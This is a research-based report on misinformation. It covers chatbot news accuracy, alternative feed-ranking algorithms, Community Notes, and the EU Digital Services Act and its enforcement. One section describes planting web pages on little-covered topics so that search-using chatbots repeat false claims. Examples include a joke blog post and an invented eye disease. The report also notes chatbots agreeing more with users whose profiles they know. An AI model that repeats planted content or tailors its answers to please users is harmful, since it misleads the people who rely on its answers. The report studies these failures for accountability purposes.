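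Comparisons between individual chatbots are less reliable, because each gave only 20 such answers per language. Meta AI's rates of 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin represent two and five answers. The definition of failure can also change the ranking. A later audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time and Western ones 24%, but most of the gap came from refusals to answer.

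These audits use questions about known falsehoods, so their error rates do not apply to news in general. Stanford HAI describes a test with 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day reporting by six regional BBC services. The best of the six chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, though the average for Hindi was only 79%. When the researchers added a false detail to the American questions, the accuracy of the four models they tested this way fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Election questions may be harder still. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

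Some errors come from pages that people plant for chatbots to find. A BBC reporter named Germain published a joke blog post about being a champion hot-dog eater, and within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating it, according to Futurism. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested the problem systematically by choosing 56 topics with little reliable information online, publishing one page on each, and questioning three chatbots. The chatbots included the planted content or a link to it in 31% of cases, and they attached a warning to only 27% of the content they used or cited. Asking sceptical questions helped only slightly.

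The 31% applies to topics with almost no competing information, which is also where propaganda is most effective. Lin and Blachez found more false answers about Taiwan, whose local news gets little international coverage, than about events in the West (35% versus 20%). *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found about 130 disinformation sources among the citations in chatbots' answers on the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

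In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and published two blog posts and two obviously fake papers about it. By April, three leading chatbots were describing it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists also cited the fake papers, and later models may be trained on the work that cites them.

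Corrections can also enter models' training data, and Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others have found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they do. But publishing a correction does not guarantee that a chatbot will use it. The British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims before and after publishing articles on them, and received misinformation both times.

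### One answer, with no public record

A feed or search page shows many items, so a reader may notice that sources disagree or that all of them look dubious. A chatbot combines what it finds into one answer. Guerra and colleagues argue that this hides the warning signs. NPR's comparison suggests that combining sources can also help, because a chatbot can weigh sources that a reader would otherwise have to judge alone. The chatbots were less likely to leave a false story entirely unchallenged than search engines were to return a first page on which every relevant result repeated it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links, with large differences between companies.

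Citations are an imperfect safeguard against errors. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind Stanford HAI's account, found no significant relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right, though six chatbots are too few to rule one out. In another study, described by NPR, the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

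A false post on X is public, so other people can reply to it or attach a correction, and researchers can count its views. Only the user and the company see a chatbot's answer, which may depend on the user's language, profile and earlier messages. Auditors can count how often a chatbot misleads them, but not how many other people received the same false answer. If they use accounts with no history, they will also miss the extra agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when a model has information about the user.

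Even the errors that auditors find can be hard to check later. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them.

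## Ranking changes that have been tested

Changing a ranking can affect every post and, in time, what people publish, while correcting chatbot answers or posts one at a time leaves the feedback loop in place. Researchers have tested a threshold for predicted replies, chronological feeds and the reranking of hostile posts. They have also tested rankings that use people's stated values or approval from opposing groups, and new ways for users to rate and correct posts. Most of these tests measured political attitudes or users' opinions of their feeds, and few measured exposure to misinformation.

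### Ranking by stated values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* replaces predicted engagement with a score built from 19 values, such as caring, achievement and dominance. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value. In simplified form, the score is

S = Σᵥ wᵥ xᵥ

Here xᵥ is how strongly the post expresses value v, and wᵥ is the user's weight for that value, which is negative if the user wants less of it. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −1. A post that rates 0.8 for caring and 0.1 for dominance scores 0.7. One that rates 0.2 for caring and 0.9 for dominance scores −0.7, no matter how many replies it would attract.

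The researchers tested value-based ranking on X users' own feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people. In the first, a questionnaire determined the weight given to each value. In the second, participants adjusted the weights themselves and watched their feeds change. They then saw the value-ranked feed and X's ordinary feed, both unlabelled, and had to pick out the value-ranked one. They could tell the two apart, though less reliably when they had adjusted several values at once. On average, the two feeds put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

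This is good evidence that people can recognise a feed built to their own specifications, but it provides little evidence about misinformation because accuracy is not one of the 19 values. For example, a kindly worded post with false medical advice could rank high for someone who values caring.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* examined source quality more directly. Its participants were Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Of the 38 who met the other conditions, 34 showed a gap between the news they said they wanted and the posts they engaged with. Twenty of them then arranged a news feed for an invented person. They found their feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and their feeds used sources with better reliability ratings. Participants put accuracy and diversity first, but kept some posts for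 entertainment or relevance. Twenty people are too few to represent young adults in general, and people may choose more worthwhile news for someone else than they would regularly read themselves.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. The results depend heavily on how a platform calculates that appeal. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives rate three posts:

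| Post | Liberal upvotes | Conservative upvotes | Total | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 | 115 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Ranking by total upvotes puts A first, ranking by the smaller number puts B first, and ranking by the most even ratio puts C first, although hardly anyone likes C.

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen used the even-ratio rule in a two-stage experiment, reported in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024). In the first stage, 497 Americans upvoted, downvoted or passed on each of 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Participants upvoted 57% of posts that agreed with their existing belief and 24% of posts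 that did not. Posts that were more toxic received more upvotes and more downvotes.

In the second stage, 995 other people gave their beliefs on each topic on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and gave their beliefs again. Each person had one of five kinds of feed:

| Feed | Posts it selected |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Most upvotes and downvotes combined |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
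| Bridging | Most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side |

The intelligence-based feed is meant to show people good arguments that their own side neglects. Its aim is an accurate group average rather than agreement. For a forecast, let T be 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The change in the group's error is

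(T − average belief after)² − (T − average belief before)²

July 2023 did set the record, so T was 100. If a group's average belief rose from 60 to 70, its squared error fell from 1,600 to 900. The researchers also averaged each person's squared error, which can stay high even when the group's error is low. Two people with beliefs of 40 and 100 have a group error of 900 but an average individual error of 1,800.

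To compare feeds, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition. The table gives the probability that a group with the bridging or intelligence-based feed did better than a group with another feed, averaged over three topics. A value of 50% means no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging: agreement on opinions | Intelligence-based: group accuracy | Intelligence-based: individual accuracy |
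|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

The personalised engagement feed, which is most like those on real platforms, led to the least agreement and the least accurate beliefs. Yet its readers found the posts more insightful than readers of the other feeds did, and gave them the most upvotes. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), the version published at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, reports the same main findings.

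The case for the two alternatives is weaker. Bridging produced less agreement than posts picked at random, possibly because the even-ratio rule favours posts like C. A University of Copenhagen press release, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, says the intelligence-based feed led to better factual judgements than engagement-based ranking. That is true only for the personalised version of engagement-based ranking. The plain version did considerably better on accuracy, even though its readers rated its posts the least civil and most emotional.

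The percentages are also less certain than they look. Each condition had about 200 people, and random halves of such a sample vary about as much as fresh samples of 200 would. Chance could easily produce an average of 65%, though the effects varied a lot by topic and some may be clearer than the averages. Another limitation is that the experiment measured beliefs moments after people had read three posts.

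Bridging can harm public debate. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million links shared on Facebook and found that a simple form of bridging raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking but could also push down links about controversial topics. An accurate article on abortion may never win much approval from one side, so it can rank below a recipe that both sides like. One possible remedy is to compare posts only with others on the same topic.

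### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five alternative ranking algorithms on real feeds. A browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group of 2,729 kept the ordinary rankings. The organisers chose two of the algorithms, and the other three came from a competition among researchers.

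| Ranker | Change to the feed | Fall in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults, moral outrage and similar posts | 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defy expectations | Not significant |
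| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds stories from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, up to 15% of the feed | 0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The researchers equate this to two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarisation, but 0.027 standard deviations would be closer to 15 months by the yearly figure cited in Allcott and colleagues' study of leaving Facebook.

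Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Even the ranker that added news did not leave people measurably better informed. The experiment is therefore evidence that the rankers reduce hostility slightly, but it gives no reason to expect fewer false beliefs. The polarisation result was significant only at the usual 5% level, which is fairly lenient for a study with ten main outcomes, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect by ranking hostile posts lower.

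The ranking changes reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into the feed, perhaps in place of posts that people liked.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still had ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller. Like other experiments on users, this one did not measure how publishers would respond. The researchers expect that response to reduce polarisation further, which is plausible but untested.

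### Less emotion, more trust

A platform could also penalise features that misinformation often has, without judging whether each post is true. Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale (2025), in *Learning to Control Misinformation*, simulated a recommender that normally matches the emotional intensity of its posts to the average user's mood. With a penalty of strength ρ, the best intensity becomes

u = average mood / (1 + ρ)

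If the average mood is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the penalty weight ρ is 2.5, the recommender aims for posts with an intensity of 0.2. The simulation used 4,000 fact-checked statements. The false ones had a mean intensity of 0.54, and the true ones 0.38. In a network of 100 simulated users, the penalty cut the false share of recommendations by about 76%, but the posts matched users' moods less closely.

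The paper presents the method as a penalty on both emotion and novelty, but in the simulation novelty never wore off, so it tested little besides emotion. Publishers could also avoid the penalty by writing falsehoods in a calm tone. And the penalty would lower the ranking of accurate reports about rightly upsetting events, such as massacres and epidemics.

Another proposal is for platforms to add a Trust button next to the Like button, which would change the reward people receive for posting. In simulated Facebook feeds, participants gave more trusts to accurate posts than to inaccurate ones, and their politics influenced their trusts less than their likes. In further experiments, people who received trusts for sharing accurate posts began to share more of them, even dull ones, and to share less misinformation. The effect was stronger after 80 posts than after 16.

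In those later experiments, however, the researchers designed the feedback to reward accuracy. Real users would sometimes trust a false post, and an organised group could coordinate its clicks on the button. No major platform has adopted the idea. Engagement did not fall in the experiments, but people using a simulated feed could not leave it for a competing platform.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

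Community Notes on X applies the idea of cross-group approval to the corrections that users write and rate. A note appears publicly if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X published the method, a form of matrix factorisation, which explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each note. In simplified form, the predicted rating by user u of note n is

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ fₙ

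A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The average rating is μ, and iᵤ is higher for generous raters. The product fᵤ fₙ is positive when the note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative when it does not. The term iₙ measures the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and the note appears if iₙ is above a threshold, originally about 0.4.

Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and fᵤ is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. Ninety people on the first side call a note helpful, and ten on the second side call it unhelpful. The model fits these ratings when 0.4 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.4 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, so fₙ is 0.5 and iₙ is 0.1, which is too low for the note to appear even though 90% of raters found it helpful. A second note that 85% of each side finds helpful has an fₙ of 0 and an iₙ of 0.45, so it appears.

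If only the first side has rated a note, many combinations of iₙ and fₙ fit equally well, so the method penalises large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large values of fₙ. In the example, iₙ + fₙ must equal 0.6, and the combination with the smallest penalty is again 0.1 and 0.5. High ratings from one side are therefore not enough to publish the note. The full system adds further checks.

The model learns the sides entirely from past ratings, so they need not be political. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, gives the example of a country where raters divide mainly over a football star. Approval from both groups would then count as broad agreement, even if everyone who rated the note supported the same political party. A false note could also appear if both sides liked it.

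### What notes achieve, and how late they come

Community Notes on X reduce sharing once they appear. An analysis of 40,074 posts with proposed notes estimated how each post would have spread without one. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 45.7%, likes by 43.5%, replies by 22.9% and views by 14.0%. These figures come from the preprint, and *Correction for Slaughter et al., Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion* (2026) amends the journal version, so the final numbers may differ. X does not automatically demote posts that have notes, so the fall presumably begins with users who read the note and decide not to share.

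Other researchers found that a note roughly halved later reposts and made a post's author 80% more likely to delete it, but reduced the overall spread of misleading posts by only 16% to 21%. If notes halve all later sharing, those figures imply that about 60% to 70% of sharing happens before a note appears.

*The trust consensus paradox*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. Delays were longer in emergencies. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims received a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. In the Southport case, the false name had already contributed to a riot by the evening after the attack.

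Requiring agreement makes notes harder to dismiss as partisan but also keeps them off some of the most divisive posts. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) warns that the system may be unable to address controversial content while keeping broad trust.

### Meta drops fact-checkers in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes, which use X's open-source algorithm. When a fact-checker rates a post false, Meta can show it to fewer people, stop recommending it and reject it as an advertisement. A note adds information but does not reduce the post's distribution or the author's income from it. However, notes can cover opinions and politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent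 physical harm or interfere with elections.

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out if it expanded notes abroad. In March 2026 the board replied that notes could improve online discussion, but that delays, the small number of published notes and their dependence on reliable outside sources raised "serious doubts" about their use against harmful misinformation. It advised Meta to keep notes out of countries in crisis or conflict and those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also advised Meta not to introduce notes in repressive countries until it can show that it protects contributors' identities.

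The board's opinion did not evaluate how well the American programme worked, and it took most of its evidence from X because Meta had published so little data. It also did not compare community notes with fact-checking, though many of the people the board consulted wanted both. Meta agreed in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) to carry out part of the board's first recommendation, which asks for regular reports on how the company chooses countries. Meta has renewed fact-checkers' contracts outside the United States for 2026, with less funding.

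### Who decides, and who would use it

All of these changes give someone power over speech. Add News relies on a list of 95 approved outlets, and a government could press a platform to shorten it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* notes that platforms have already removed harmless posts and penalised members of minorities for quoting the abuse they receive. Letting users set their own weights spreads this power, and the social network Bluesky already lets people choose among feed algorithms. But a person who enjoys conspiracy theories can choose a feed full of them. Community Notes also moves decisions to users, but the company still sets the threshold. The Oversight Board also warns that a majority could approve notes that mislead people about a minority.

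Users can be mistaken about what informs them, so asking them what they want is not enough to decide what a feed should show. Burton's participants gave the highest insight ratings to the feed that left them with the least accurate beliefs. A platform that trained its ranker on those ratings would make the problem worse. Asking about accuracy instead of insight might work better, but users would still have to recognise false claims.

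Competition may lead platforms to drop even a successful change, because they earn money from the time people spend on them. If someone uses Facebook for 30 minutes a day, a loss of 22 seconds is about 1.2%, and a company may not accept that loss for a benefit that brings in no revenue. The increase on X suggests that this conflict is not inevitable. In *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026), Lorenz-Spreen acknowledges that a better algorithm has little value "if users just leave the platform". Burton and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary. A rule for all large platforms would prevent any one of them from losing users to less careful rivals, but it would also give governments more influence over what people see.

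## What the law requires and what outsiders can check

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. The Act does not prescribe a formula for ranking content.

### Harm without an identifiable victim

A discrimination claim needs a person or group that is worse off than others. In EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts people of a certain sex, ethnic origin or other protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. In 2008 the EU's highest court held that an employer discriminates by publicly announcing that it will not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even if no rejected applicant comes forward. Such an announcement still disadvantages a known group. If a new ranking system doubles every group's exposure to low-credibility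 posts, no group is worse off than another, so discrimination law offers no remedy.

The DSA uses a different category, "systemic risk". Under Article 34, very large platforms must assess four kinds of risk at least once a year: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and well-being. Discrimination counts as harm to fundamental rights, so tests of fairness between groups cover part of one of these four kinds. Article 34 does not name misinformation, but *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) explains that it falls under civic discourse, elections and public security.

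Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to these risks, and Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The Act sets no limit on how many misleading posts a feed may show. It also gives little guidance on civic discourse. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) attributes this lack of guidance to disagreement among member states about platforms' responsibility for political speech.

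Other articles give users and researchers some insight into ranking. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to non-public data for studying systemic risks. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling (analysing personal data to predict things such as a user's interests). This may not reduce misinformation, because platforms can meet the requirement with a chronological feed, and in the 2020 Facebook experiment the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked one.

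### Fines and open cases

The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Before deciding, it issues preliminary findings, which the company can contest.

| Company | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Paid checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine (December 2025), challenged in court |
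| X | Risks from the chatbot Grok | Investigation open |
| Temu | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million fine (May 2026) |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings (February 2026) |
| Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings (July 2026) |
| TikTok | Repeated recommendations of similar videos | Preliminary findings (November 2026) |
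| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary findings (December 2026) |

The fine against X was the first under the Act, but Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out that it did not concern ranking. In July the Commission approved X's plan for correcting the breaches and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X*. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case.

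The Grok investigation followed a scandal in late 2025 and early 2026, when X users used the chatbot to sexualise photographs of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X had by then integrated Grok into its platform, but none of its three annual risk reports assessed the chatbot. This omission matters because a platform that can choose which of its systems to assess can leave out the riskiest. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

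The European Commission treated Temu's poor risk assessment as a serious breach in itself. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the shopping platform had relied on general information about online retail and had not properly examined how its recommender could amplify illegal products.

The November case against TikTok concerns a feedback loop in which the "For You" feed recommends more videos about sadness or body image the more a user interacts with them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the case the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They concluded that tapping "not interested"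 stops working after a while, and that TikTok's software for spreading out similar videos is ineffective.

In its own risk report, TikTok rated the danger from such engagement as medium-high before countermeasures and medium after them. It supported the lower rating by citing removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the countermeasure applies to videos that TikTok allows. As Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, removal figures therefore cannot show whether a user still receives a fifth video on the same theme.

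The two fines do not concern misinformation either. The cases show that the Commission is willing to examine ranking, but they do not yet show that it can prove harm to public knowledge.

### Misinformation in the platforms' own reports

Some platforms have become more reluctant to discuss misinformation. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, compared platforms' 2025 risk reports with earlier ones. YouTube replaced the words "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information" and dropped several sections on elections. Meta now discusses disinformation mainly as a problem of coordinated fake accounts and says society has no consensus on what misinformation is. TikTok, by contrast, added detail on fact-checking. X largely reused its previous text and redacted many of its moderation figures.

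The civil-society groups Liberties and EPD found a more basic gap in the same reports. Their *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) concludes that platforms mostly blame "bad actors" for harm and treat their own ranking as neutral infrastructure that others misuse. The reports contain no amplification rates and no comparison with what would have happened under another design, so outsiders cannot judge whether a countermeasure works. The Act also requires yearly independent audits, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that auditors use inconsistent methods and that their work varies widely in technical depth.

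Outsiders have tried to supply some of the missing numbers. In Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), misinformation made up about 25% of the sampled posts on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X and 8% on Instagram, with widely seen posts counting for more. The samples came from searches on subjects that often attract falsehoods, so the percentages don't apply to everything people see. They also measure exposure only under the current ranking, so they can't show whether that ranking amplifies misinformation.

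### China, Britain and the United States

China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. Providers must also promote "mainstream" values, so the rules both protect users and help the government control what they read.

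Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess how their algorithms spread illegal content and content harmful to children. It makes it a crime to send some knowingly false messages, but gives platforms no general duty to deal with lawful misinformation that adults see. The parliamentary committee that investigated the Southport riots reported that the Act would have made little difference to the misleading posts even if fully in force.

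In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability as publishers of their users' posts. Some plaintiffs therefore argue that ranking is part of the product's design, for which the company is responsible. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations, and lower courts have reached different conclusions. In 2024 an appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok for recommending a dangerous "blackout challenge" to her daughter, who died attempting it. In 2025 another appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the gunman who killed nine people at a church in Charleston, because the court regarded arranging posts as publishing.

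The plaintiff in K.G.M. v. Meta won by attacking addictive design instead of particular posts. But such lawsuits still require a plaintiff who was personally injured. If millions of people come to know slightly less about vaccines, no individual has an obvious claim. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider that risk before anyone sues.

### The free-speech objection

The US government calls the DSA a tool of censorship. A more careful version of this objection is that "civic discourse" is a vague term, so a company facing a fine of 6% of its turnover has an incentive to protect itself by demoting any lawful post on a disputed subject. People whose posts lose reach this way may never find out. Officials could also use the threat of an investigation to discourage criticism of the government.

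Every feed already demotes most posts, so the choice is between different ranking rules, which partly answers the concern about free speech. Platforms must also treat damage to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, which gives them a legal reason not to suppress too much. In the TikTok case, officials stressed that they were not asking it to remove content. They want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch, a change that favours no political view.

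This reply works well for changes to the signals a feed uses, but less well for misinformation, because demoting false posts requires someone to decide which ones are false. Even the TikTok case depends on a judgement that repeated videos about sadness are harmful while repeated videos about football are not. Rules that require platforms to measure and publish exposure are easier to defend than rules about which lawful claims to demote.

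### Thirteen gaps in X's code

Measurement depends on access, and access to source code is the rarest kind. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, on news apps, had inspected source code. They therefore audited the version of X's recommender code that the company voluntarily published in September 2025, which is about 615,000 lines long.

The researchers started from the finished feed and worked backwards. They used X's public statements to identify components that were supposedly live or new. For each one, they checked that the released software actually reaches it, then traced its inputs back to their origin. They found 13 "dead-ends", where working code depends on something X has not released. If they hadn't checked which code was reachable, they would also have counted 36 references to settings in leftover 2023 code that no longer runs.

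They sorted components into four classes:

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example | Dead-ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its values | Formula that converts an account's reputation to a 0–100 scale | 0 |
| II | The rule, but not the values in use | Penalty for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow | 3 |
| III | That the software calls a service, and what comes back | Grok's labels for each post | 6 |
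| IV | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds | 4 |

The components that determine how posts are filtered and ranked are mostly in classes III and IV. An external model, which is not in the release, predicts 15 kinds of reaction to each post. The code combines such predictions using 30 weights, all with a default value of zero. With these defaults, the formula gives every post a score of zero.

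X has ordinary reasons for some of this secrecy, since competitors could copy its models and spammers could evade its filters. In 2023 X published the design of its classifier for abusive posts, though not the trained model. The 2025 version adds another obstacle by using Grok, a language model that outsiders cannot inspect. Grok can attach 13 labels and other annotations to a post, and four filters can remove posts that it marks as spam, violence, gore or adult content. The filters are public, but what counts as spam depends on Grok. Even with the model and its prompts, auditors would need the labels that X stored, because Grok might label the same post differently the next time.

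The audit still helps researchers decide what to ask for. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. X no longer applies those boosts, but its ranking model still takes as an input whether a post's author pays, and the effect of that input is unknown. A researcher could ask X to score the same posts with the input switched on and off.

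Bekavac and Mayer can describe only the released code, not what X runs. They also did not examine the rewritten version that X began publishing in January 2026. X's release of its ranking weights in August has at least narrowed the gap between the public code and the system X runs.

### Code, data and experiments

Researchers have so far had little success obtaining non-public data. No platform cooperated when Science Feedback sought such data, including payment records. According to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, requests made under Article 40 in January 2026 had received no response when the group published its results that March. Article 40 does not mention source code, but it does not rule out requests for it.

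Suppose researchers suspect a loop in which people reply angrily to posts and then receive more posts that anger them. With the complete code, the researchers could establish that predicted replies raise a post's score and that new replies enter the training data. That would show the loop is possible, but not how many people it affects. With logs of what each user saw and did, they could check whether people who reply to such posts receive more of them after the next model update. But an increase might have another cause, such as an election that made those people angrier.

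The platform could separate these explanations by ignoring replies when it ranks posts for a random group of users, then comparing their feeds with everyone else's. To include the effect of retraining, it would have to train a separate model for each group. Measuring how publishers adapt would take the larger experiments described earlier.

Regulators do not always need to see a platform's algorithm in detail. An official told reporters that the TikTok investigation "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Outside testing can show that a feed keeps repeating harmful videos, but code and internal data are more useful for working out which component to change.

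Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them make a platform run a new experiment, though platforms already run many of their own. According to an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, the company had withheld protections against repeated harmful content from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022, which is a strong reason for independent ethical review of such tests. Comparing that group with other users would also give far better evidence of whether the protections work than counting removed videos.
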